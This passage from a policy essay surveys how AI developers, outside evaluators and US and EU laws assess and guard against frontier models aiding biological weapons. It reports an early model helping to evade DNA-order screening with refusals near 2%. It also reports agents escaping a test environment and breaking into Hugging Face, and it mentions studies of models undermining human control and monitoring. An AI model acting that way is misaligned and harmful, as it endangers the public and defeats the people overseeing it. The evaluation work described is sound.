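In Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds, the "non-expert" is someone with some technical education, not a beginner. Google DeepMind defines its actor by resources rather than skill, but Anterola and colleagues infer that the company has a similar level of expertise in mind.

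The same label can also mean different things at different companies. A model that helped people with very little skill make a known biological weapon would be "Critical" at Microsoft but only "High" at OpenAI. Amazon's threshold requires that the person could "reliably" produce and deploy the weapon, and Meta's requires that small groups could "consistently" carry out the laboratory work. Read strictly, both thresholds require people to succeed in the laboratory, not just to receive helpful advice.

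Developers agree less on the upper tier. Google DeepMind and Amazon don't have one. When Anterola and colleagues wrote, OpenAI had not published evaluations that specified what would count as reaching Critical in biology, and its tests on GPT-5.5 were meant only to rule Critical out. The GPT-6.2 system card does include a separate group of tests for that threshold.

### Deciding on all the evidence

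One test is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, so the Forum advises companies to decide on the accumulated results of several. It identifies five abilities that would be strong signs of non-expert uplift if the model were much better at them than other available resources:

- thinking up or assessing ideas for a threat, using expert-level scientific reasoning
- helping someone acquire materials and equipment
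- helping with design and formulation, for example by troubleshooting a protocol
- helping someone release or deploy a weapon
- carrying out biological research without human direction

The Forum recommends benchmarks and representative laboratory tasks for autonomous research, and red-team exercises with experts for ideation. Controlled studies are better for testing whether a model can help non-experts troubleshoot, and may also reveal something about acquisition and release. The Forum cites predicting the results of unpublished experiments as an example of expert-level reasoning, which OpenAI later tested in Bio-Probe.

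The Forum admits that no one yet knows which combination of results is enough. GPT-6.2 Astra's results were mixed, and OpenAI reasonably concluded from them that the model was High and not Critical. Weighing all the results together protects a company from being misled by one unusual score, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell which result would have changed the decision.

### Acting when a capability cannot be ruled out

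Anthropic made the first precautionary decision of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections called ASL-3 (for "AI Safety Level"). It had not shown that the model could give someone with basic technical training enough help to make a weapon, but it could not rule this out, as it had been able to do for earlier models. Anterola and colleagues describe the decision as provisional and precautionary.

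OpenAI soon did the same. In July 2025, it announced in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it would treat the new product, which could browse the web and run code by itself, as High in biology and chemistry and turn on the matching safeguards. In August, OpenAI also treated GPT-5 as High, though it stated that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met the High threshold. It treated GPT-5.5 as High in April 2026.

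Waiting for proof that a model is dangerous would be a bad policy, because the most direct proof would require an experiment that no company can run, in which people without expertise try to make a weapon with the model's help. Companies can run only indirect tests, which are better at showing that a model is safe than that it is dangerous. A model that can't answer basic questions about laboratory work is unlikely to guide a novice through a difficult project, but a novice may still fail in the laboratory with help from a model that answers them better than specialists do. As models improve, a company therefore loses its evidence of safety long before it has good evidence of danger.

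The costs of a mistake are also very uneven. Unnecessary safeguards inconvenience legitimate biologists, whereas missing ones could contribute to mass deaths.

The same has happened outside biology. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. Later that year, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in cybersecurity for a new model.

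Assessments have produced different results. In November 2025, Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3 Pro as below the company's biology threshold. The model may have been less capable in biology than rival models, or Google DeepMind may have set a higher threshold or demanded stronger evidence. Developers' thresholds differ too much to show which explanation is right.

Anthropic was less cautious about its upper threshold. In April 2026 that threshold covered any model that could "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced expert teams make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic conceded in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that, on a literal reading, its model and "many models already" gave significant help of this kind. It decided that the literal reading did not match the risk it was worried about, and that the model had not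 crossed the threshold.

The following month Anthropic rewrote the threshold, it said, "to better track the threat model of concern". A model must now be able to substitute for one of a small number of leading specialists, perhaps a few hundred people, whom a team would otherwise need to recruit. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. The new threshold requires more help from the model than the old one did, but the weapon can be less harmful and need only be capable of causing an event comparable to COVID-19.

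The old wording was probably poor, since a good search engine also gives experts significant help. Developers want to keep the flexibility to fix such problems within weeks. But Anthropic changed the threshold just after acknowledging that its models might already be over it, which is when an outsider would most want someone else to decide.

OpenAI's latest decisions sound firmer. Mowshowitz quotes its November 2026 conclusion that GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, Sol, "meet" the High threshold for biology and chemistry. OpenAI no longer says only that it is treating them as though they did. It also judged that both had reached Critical in cybersecurity, though not in biology.

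Anthropic also released two new models that month. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. For both companies, the lower threshold now barely distinguishes one leading model from the next, so the upper threshold matters more.

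### What crossing a threshold triggers

In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model rated High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends which safeguards to require.

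Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that cross its lower threshold. These include classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways past the safeguards, and security against theft. For models that cross the upper threshold, it would apply protections that are at least as strong to a wider range of uses, and send policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to the most worrying threats. It recommends that the industry go further by securing its models even against well-resourced attackers, but it does not commit to meeting that standard on its own.

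Most frameworks describe safeguards in general terms without specifying which ones suit biology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (July 2025) partly fills this gap by sorting safeguards into five groups according to what they do.

"Capability limitation" means keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model, for example by removing hazardous documents from its training data. This is difficult because vaccine researchers need much of the same knowledge, and because a model can sometimes infer the missing knowledge from related material.

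"Behavioural alignment" means training the model to refuse harmful requests. The knowledge remains in the model, and further training can undo the refusals. This makes the approach weaker for models whose weights anyone can download.

"Detection and intervention" covers the classifiers that check requests and answers, as well as longer-term monitoring of accounts for suspicious patterns. Its main drawback is that it can block legitimate science.

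Access control limits who can use a model or some of its abilities. A company might release a model first to a small group of verified researchers, or require proof of identity. Such checks can exclude legitimate users and raise privacy concerns.

In the final group, "supporting ecosystem mitigations", developers help others who can stop an attack. They might share intelligence about misuse with governments, or work with DNA suppliers on better ways to check orders and customers.

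The Forum also sorts safeguards by whether they operate inside the model, in the software around it, or in society at large. Only refusal training and automated monitoring appear in every member's framework. Other ideas are experimental, such as teaching a model false information about dangerous procedures, which could also mislead honest researchers. The Forum does not recommend a particular combination, because researchers are still working out how well each safeguard withstands attack.

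It does recommend using several at once that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. For instance, OpenAI's classifiers made up for refusals that SecureBio found missing in an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra.

Companies keep adjusting the trade-off between safeguards and convenience for biologists. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026, Anthropic cut the number of blocked biology requests to Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false alarms. It continued to block work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could serve either medicine or weapons.

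The Forum advises companies to verify that their safeguards work once they are in place. Anthropic set a goal of building an in-house method for finding weaknesses in its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system, compared it with the programmes it ran between April and September 2026, and met the goal in October, almost three months early.

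Even a strong classifier protects only the conversations it covers. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*).

A company's safeguards also don't cover other companies' models. The Forum expects advanced abilities to become cheaper and to spread, and a safeguard on one model may eventually be pointless if another developer offers similar abilities without one. Defences outside the AI industry, such as DNA suppliers screening their orders, would then matter most. When the Forum published its taxonomy, the law did not require this screening, and some suppliers did not do it.

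## The case for testing by outside evaluators

A company that tests its own model also earns money from releasing it. Even honest staff may choose a lenient baseline, stop looking once the results seem reassuring, or read an unclear score in the company's favour. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, made a similar complaint in a keynote summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. She said that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", and that this can bias the results and make them hard to apply elsewhere.

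Outside evaluation doesn't entirely remove the conflict of interest, because the company usually chooses the evaluator. The Federation of American Scientists objects in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims about AI still depend on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies picked.

Developers may also need outside evaluators for their knowledge of biology. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that developers may lack the data or expertise for highly specialised or classified subjects, and that a biosecurity specialist may notice risks that an AI researcher would miss. It says outsiders can check the developer's own work, for example by asking whether its questions about laboratory protocols test the step that holds attackers back. They can also test the model with their own methods, or design tests for the developer to use internally. An outsider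 who only designs tests for the developer is close to being a contractor, and adds expertise but little independence.

### The developers' reply

Developers accept outside testing but want to limit it. In August 2025, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" a company's internal work. It recommended giving assessors only the information they need, and protecting training data and model weights.

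Security is part of the reason, because an evaluator with access to a model without safeguards has something an attacker would want to use. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a small organisation with privileged access is an obvious target. The British defence think tank RUSI (2026) has set out a matrix of kinds of access and their security risks, in a project supported by Google.

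Confidentiality is a weaker objection, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) uses it as an argument for outside testing. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the material to evaluators, who report their evidence and conclusions. Review by someone outside the company matters more when the public can't see the evidence.

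The remaining objections concern time, money and people. The Frontier Model Forum notes that few organisations can carry out outside evaluations securely and rigorously, and that few experts understand both biology and how to get the best performance out of a model. Assessors also design their studies differently, which makes results hard to compare. A company with a launch date may not want to wait for the results.

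### SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio had 18 days to test GPT-6.2 Astra. It got access on 26 October 2026, sent preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated launch candidates on 6 November, and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

SecureBio compared the version without safeguards, the versions with only their classifiers switched off, and the three with full protection. This let it tell which layer of protection had stopped a request, which nobody can learn from the public version alone.

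SecureBio used four kinds of test:

- **Knowledge benchmarks.** Five sets of difficult questions, including the Virology Capabilities Test, covered biological research and laboratory work.
- **Agentic benchmarks.** The model had to complete two kinds of long task by itself. One was to rebuild published biological AI tools from the scientific papers describing them, and the other tested whether it could evade the checks on DNA orders.
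- **A refusal benchmark.** This test, BioTIER, measured whether the model refused hazardous questions and answered harmless ones.
- **Manual assessment.** SecureBio's virologists questioned the model themselves to see what it knew and how willing it was to answer high-risk questions.

OpenAI suggested ways to draw out the model's full ability, but SecureBio chose its own methods. The version without safeguards scored between 77.9% and 106.6% on the task of rebuilding biological tools, sometimes beating the published tool. It scored slightly lower than its predecessor on the DNA-order task.

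The most important result was that refusals on that second task fell from 100% in earlier models to 2.1% in the early version with its classifiers off. OpenAI corrected this after SecureBio reported it. In some cases the early version replaced the hazardous part of the request with something harmless and then continued to help. SecureBio considers this incomplete protection because the help might still be useful for the original purpose.

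SecureBio could recognise the change because it had given earlier OpenAI models the same test in the same configuration. Evaluators build up such a record by working with a company repeatedly, and a newcomer would have had no earlier results to compare the 2.1% with. SecureBio also reported its first findings within four days of getting access, so at least some outside testing is fast enough for a commercial schedule.

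The episode is weaker evidence that outsiders can restrain a company. OpenAI might have found the fault on its own, SecureBio had no power to require a fix, and the fix apparently didn't delay the launch. A harder test would be a finding that OpenAI disputed, or a fault that it could fix only by postponing the release.

The schedule also limited what could be examined, because SecureBio had a week between receiving the updated versions and delivering its final report. By then OpenAI knew which test the model had failed, so a perfect score on the same test shows that the update worked for those requests, but not that it would withstand an attacker who kept trying new approaches. There was also no time for a laboratory study with volunteers.

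Some problems would not appear in a release candidate however long an outsider tested it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists several, including dangers that arise while a company uses a model internally and failures in the company's safety procedures, such as monitoring that doesn't cover every use. Apollo is mainly concerned with AI systems escaping human control, but the point about procedures applies to biology too. For example, Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 11 months of exchanges with contractors, which testing a finished model would not have revealed.

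### BioTIER and what happens after release

Safeguards can also change after outside evaluators finish testing. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that SecureBio now uses to track these changes. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of expert review.

The prompts fall into three tiers, each with its own recommendation about who should get an answer.

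| Tier | Prompts | Content | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | A narrow set of the highest-risk topics | No general user; some biosecurity specialists after additional vetting |
| Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern | 149 | Research with real scientific uses and notable potential for misuse | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including questions that come close to the boundary | Everyone |

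A model gets one score for refusing the 398 prompts in the two higher tiers and another for answering the 144 in the lowest. Two scores are necessary because a model that refused everything would get a perfect first score but be useless to biologists. The specialists also varied the tone, length and directness of the prompts, so that a model can't do well just by reacting to alarming words. Marshall and colleagues label each prompt with the likely skill of the person asking, which the Frontier Model Forum's classification does not do.

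While writing the paper, the researchers repeated the test on one leading model from each of four developers and found that refusals had changed in both directions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal score rose from 46% to 74%. Its earlier refusals had all come from the model itself, but almost all the later ones came from a separate filter, which suggests that Google had added a filter or made an existing one stricter.

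Since October 2026, SecureBio has run BioTIER regularly on models from ten developers. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that most scores barely moved in the first month, but two models' scores changed a lot. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless prompts on 29 October and 56.7% on 5 November, or about 28 more prompts, while still refusing nearly every hazardous one. The increase fits Anthropic's statement that it had continued to reduce false alarms, although the model still failed to answer more than four in ten harmless prompts.

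The change in xAI's Grok 4.7 was more worrying. Its refusal score fell from 88.5% in early October to about 80%, equivalent to refusing roughly 34 fewer hazardous prompts. Users gained very little from this, because the model already answered almost all the harmless prompts. SecureBio attributes the changes in both models to the filters around them, because the number of requests those filters blocked also changed.

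A system card describes a model's safeguards at or just before launch, so a reader who relied on one could be wrong about either model within weeks. Public tracking also needs no special access, and a company can't easily prevent it by declining to cooperate. But BioTIER measures how a model responds to a direct question, not to someone who keeps trying after a refusal. SecureBio also drew the line between the tiers itself, and a company could reasonably disagree about where some of the prompts belong.

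### On whose terms

Deeper testing than this requires a company's permission, and the company can attach conditions. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include evaluation organisations, has published AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum conditions for an independent assessment. It includes a checklist that evaluators complete to show readers how they worked. SecureBio reviewed its GPT-6.2 assessment against the standard. However, AEF-1 can't require companies to give evaluators access.

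In September 2026, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside companies. Anthropic and OpenAI had both just promised to admit such evaluators. Anthropic has since given six METR employees access to its internal tools. OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them have described their terms, Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The US and UK government institutes have a separate arrangement with developers.

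| Arrangement | Who controls access | Who sets the scope | Who controls redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Evaluator Forum's letter | The company should give evaluators the same access as its own highly privileged staff | Evaluators should be free to choose any reasonable method | Evaluators should have full editorial control; the company may redact only for listed reasons and for a limited time |
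| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, which gives employee-like access | Anthropic's pledge is broad, covering safety commitments, incidents and training | METR publishes without a veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which decides on each further request | Agreed in advance: OpenAI's tests of model alignment | Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can ask it to remove non-public information |
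| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI, within agreed limits | Agreed in advance: whether models undermine human control | Apollo publishes two reports; OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information |
| US and UK government institutes | Developers, voluntarily | Each institute sets its own priorities | Institutes publish some findings; developers choose what to include in system cards |

METR has the strongest position of the organisations working inside companies. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that Anthropic can't block METR's conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) says the company can remove certain sensitive findings. Anthropic also uses SecureBio as an evaluator.

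OpenAI's terms are stricter. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. However, Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it will report which access requests OpenAI refused.

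Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but it can remove the evidence behind such a finding. Apollo may explain how this affected its conclusions, which could matter a good deal. Apollo has said that OpenAI narrowed the pilot, and researchers from Nightingale have warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, which OpenAI started voluntarily, but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise.

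*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. SecureBio's experience suggests that a short delay is reasonable. It published its findings on 2 December, after OpenAI had corrected the fault and released the model.

OpenAI's four embedded assessments examine whether models behave as intended, whether monitoring would catch them if they didn't, and what happens inside a model during training. None is about biology, so the people with the deepest access to OpenAI are studying other risks. SecureBio still tests OpenAI's models on biology from outside, over a few weeks before release.

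### How independent the outsiders are

Access inside a company can also compromise evaluators' independence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges doubts that an accountant with such ties to a client could audit it.

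AEF-1 covers only some of these conflicts. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that its checklist has a question about whether evaluators currently work for the company or a direct competitor, but none about whether they recently did or are about to. In one assessment of Anthropic, METR answered "No" to that question while one of its evaluators was discussing a job with the company. Scientific journals commonly ask about the past few years, and the AI Evaluator Forum could easily do the same.

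Another gap is that AEF-1 bars a company from controlling its assessor but does not expressly bar the company's rivals from doing so. In 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors. Bak-Coleman finds no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it.

The hardest conflict of interest to remove is an evaluator's hope of being invited back, because it could lose access to the next model if its report is critical. Disclosing the conflict doesn't remove that risk. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks companies not to retaliate and asks for funding that would continue after an unwelcome finding. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, only access and free use of the models, and had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Few evaluators can count on that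 much. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for companies to pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start, so that no evaluator would depend on the company it was assessing.

Industry funding could create new problems. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it might struggle to meet the letter's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

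### Testing by government institutes

Government institutes avoid some of these difficulties because taxpayers fund them. They may also have access to classified knowledge of biological weapons that a company or non-profit would lack. UK AISI, the British institute, lists chemical and biological misuse among its priorities.

The institutes still depend on developers for early access. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had worked with both institutes and with private evaluators on its o3 model, and that outside assessors had received both early versions and final launch candidates. OpenAI reports their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", so it decides how much readers of the cards learn. The institutes also publish their own work, though they have good reasons to leave out hazardous details.

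The two institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members are trying to agree on sound methods for testing advanced AI. Common methods would make results easier to compare across countries and companies, but they would not give an institute the right to test a model that its developer declined to share.

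## The case for binding rules, and the laws already in force

SecureBio, METR and the government institutes can test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. Supporters of binding rules don't want this to depend on the developer's goodwill, and lawmakers have given them part of what they want. California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that start to apply in 2027, and the European Union gained the power to enforce its own rules in August 2026. These laws require developers to have some process for assessing biological risk and to tell the public or a regulator about it. They don't specify any biology test that a developer must run or require a regulator's approval before a release.

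### Why supporters of law distrust voluntary promises

Thorough testing takes time, and a company that delays a model to finish testing may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Anthropic gave a similar reason for withdrawing one of its promises in February 2026. The same reasoning supports legislation, because if every developer has to meet a requirement, none is put at a disadvantage by meeting it.

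A company can also rewrite its own policy. Anthropic needed no outside approval to replace its upper biology threshold in May 2026. A regulator that wanted to relax a legal threshold would normally have to announce the change and defend it in public.

Voluntary standards also reach only the companies that adopt them. The Frontier Model Forum compared thresholds at six companies, while SecureBio tracks models from ten developers. Someone looking for help with a weapon could pick the model with the weakest protections, so the least careful developer may matter more than the average one. California's legislature raised a related concern at the start of SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), finding that the major developers already publish safety frameworks but that some report too little, or too inconsistently, to protect the public.

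Some developers now want legislation. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, who called industry standards "a good first step" but not enough alone. Microsoft, which helped found the Frontier Model Forum, now recommends legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities and government evaluation of advanced models. A large company's support for a rule suggests that developers could accept it, but doesn't prove that the rule is good, because a large company can afford to comply with rules that would burden a small competitor.

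### What could go wrong with binding rules

Nobody yet knows which combination of test results shows that a model is dangerous. If a legislature chose a benchmark today, companies might have to keep running it long after models had saturated it, and they might put less effort into better tests. John Bailey argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, that lawmakers should start by requiring transparency, because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

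*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and twelve others (2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early can entrench policies that don't work, while waiting can leave the public exposed. Its answer is the approach it sees in SB 53: companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, government bodies check the companies' claims, and lawmakers use the findings to write better rules later.

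The dilemma is a good reason not to name specific tests in a statute. But duties to test, publish the results and report accidents are useful whichever test turns out to be best, so the dilemma is a weak reason to oppose them.

Cost is another concern. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the original version of her state's law, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then aligned the law with California's. According to a California State Assembly analysis, California's lawmakers had already responded to opponents' concerns by raising the revenue at which the main duties apply from $100 million to $500 million and dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

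The remaining duties should cost little for a company that already publishes a framework and system cards, since a system card can serve as the report that California requires for each new model. The rules could also burden biologists, because a developer that fears a penalty has a reason to block more requests, including harmless ones.

Finally, several governments may regulate the same thing in slightly different ways. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork" of state laws. President Trump had already acted on this objection in December 2025, when he ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (DWT, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

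State laws on frontier models are fairly uniform so far. DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that California, New York and Illinois use the same template and have in effect created a national standard. A developer can probably write one framework for all three states, but it will have to file documents with three agencies and meet different deadlines. Duplication would become a bigger problem if each state began to require its own biology tests.

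### Three degrees of obligation

People who argue about regulating AI may have different duties in mind. The lightest is to publish a safety framework and follow it. The developer chooses its own tests and thresholds but breaks the law if it ignores them.

A stricter law would require companies to test to a standard set by someone else, such as a regulator or a standards body. Outsiders could then compare companies' results, and no company could pass by choosing an easy test.

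The strictest binding rule would require developers to get the government's permission before releasing a model, much as a drug company needs approval for a new medicine. A power to block releases would be weaker, because an overworked regulator would let a model through by default instead of holding it up.

The argument from competition favours stricter laws, because a company that only has to follow its own framework can still compete by promising less. The objection that the tests are immature also becomes stronger as laws become stricter, since a regulator that sets a standard or blocks a release has to know which results are worrying.

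### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, according to DWT (2025), and has applied since 1 January 2026. Hochul signed the amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) in March 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly) on 6 July. As of December 2026, only the duties in California's law have begun.

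All three laws cover general-purpose models whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. The main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller developers of such models must publish basic facts about them, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

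A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three kinds of behaviour. The one relevant to biosafety is giving someone expert-level help to make or release a biological weapon or another weapon of mass destruction.

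The laws also set a baseline, which the Frontier Model Forum left to each company. They exclude information that people can find "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't defend its model by saying that last year's models gave the same answer. The exclusion probably doesn't cover a model that works out why a particular experiment failed, because no website contains that advice. But the laws don't define "materially contribute", so the term is as vague as the companies' "significant" uplift.

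A large developer must publish a framework covering ten subjects. Several are directly relevant to biology: the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, how it assesses models against them, what safeguards it applies, and how it uses third parties to check the risks and the safeguards. When it releases a new model, it must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part.

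These duties do little to guarantee a good biology test. A developer whose framework describes only a single multiple-choice benchmark could comply by running it, while one that promises a controlled study for every model and skips one could owe up to $1 million. Companies therefore have some reason to promise little and describe it vaguely. New York's law requires developers to describe their approach "in detail", a phrase missing from the California and Illinois laws, but it doesn't define how much detail is enough.

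Developers can also change their frameworks, but they must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic replaced its biology threshold, and it did not require the company to get anyone's approval.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
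| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Outside review | Developer discloses how far outsiders were involved | Developer discloses how far outsiders were involved | The same disclosure, plus an annual independent audit |
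| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York and Illinois will also bar a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state until it has filed its ownership and contact details and paid its share of the running costs. This is a legal condition on release, but it does not depend on how the model performs in tests.

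California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents," but losing control of a model or having its weights stolen counts as one only if it causes death or injury. Illinois and New York use the same definition. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. California said the event fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom was wrong to veto Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, two years earlier.

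The same gap affects biology. A developer would have to report a biological attack that its model had materially contributed to, but probably not a case where a user got dangerous help and was stopped before anyone was harmed. Regulators will therefore not hear about many of the near misses they could learn the most from.

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an independent audit. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on site. The developer must publish the report, with any permitted redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

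Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reported disclosure to independent verification. The move partly addresses a complaint about California's law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state would have to find violations through media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions.

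The auditor will check whether the developer followed the law and its own framework, but doesn't have to test the model. A developer with a weak biology test could therefore pass the audit by running that test as its framework describes. Developers will also choose and pay their own auditors, who may hope to be hired again.

None of the three laws covers a developer that reaches the same abilities with less computing power. They also exclude developers of specialised biological tools, because they cover only general-purpose models. This is a serious omission. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a warning from academic researchers that developers often release biological models without basic safety assessments. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to some of the definitions each year, starting by January 2027, but its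 remit is to keep them focused on well-resourced frontier developers.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers more models than American law does and requires more of their developers. Its strictest rules for general-purpose AI apply to models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. It sets no minimum number of deaths for systemic risk, which it defines as a risk that is specific to the most capable models, could spread at scale, and could significantly affect the European market through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

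Developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests. They must also reduce the systemic risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

The detail on biology comes from a code of practice, which developers can sign and follow to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter lists four risks that every signatory must assess, one of which is that a model could enable chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents. Including accidents partly addresses GovAI's complaint that work on AI risk concentrates on misuse.

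Signatories must write a safety framework and send a report on each model to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. They must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or the developer has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. They must report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

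According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the code also requires each signatory to assign people to oversee risk, own it, support and monitor its management, and provide assurance. The signatory must describe this arrangement in its framework and give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The American state laws call for internal governance practices but in much less detail.

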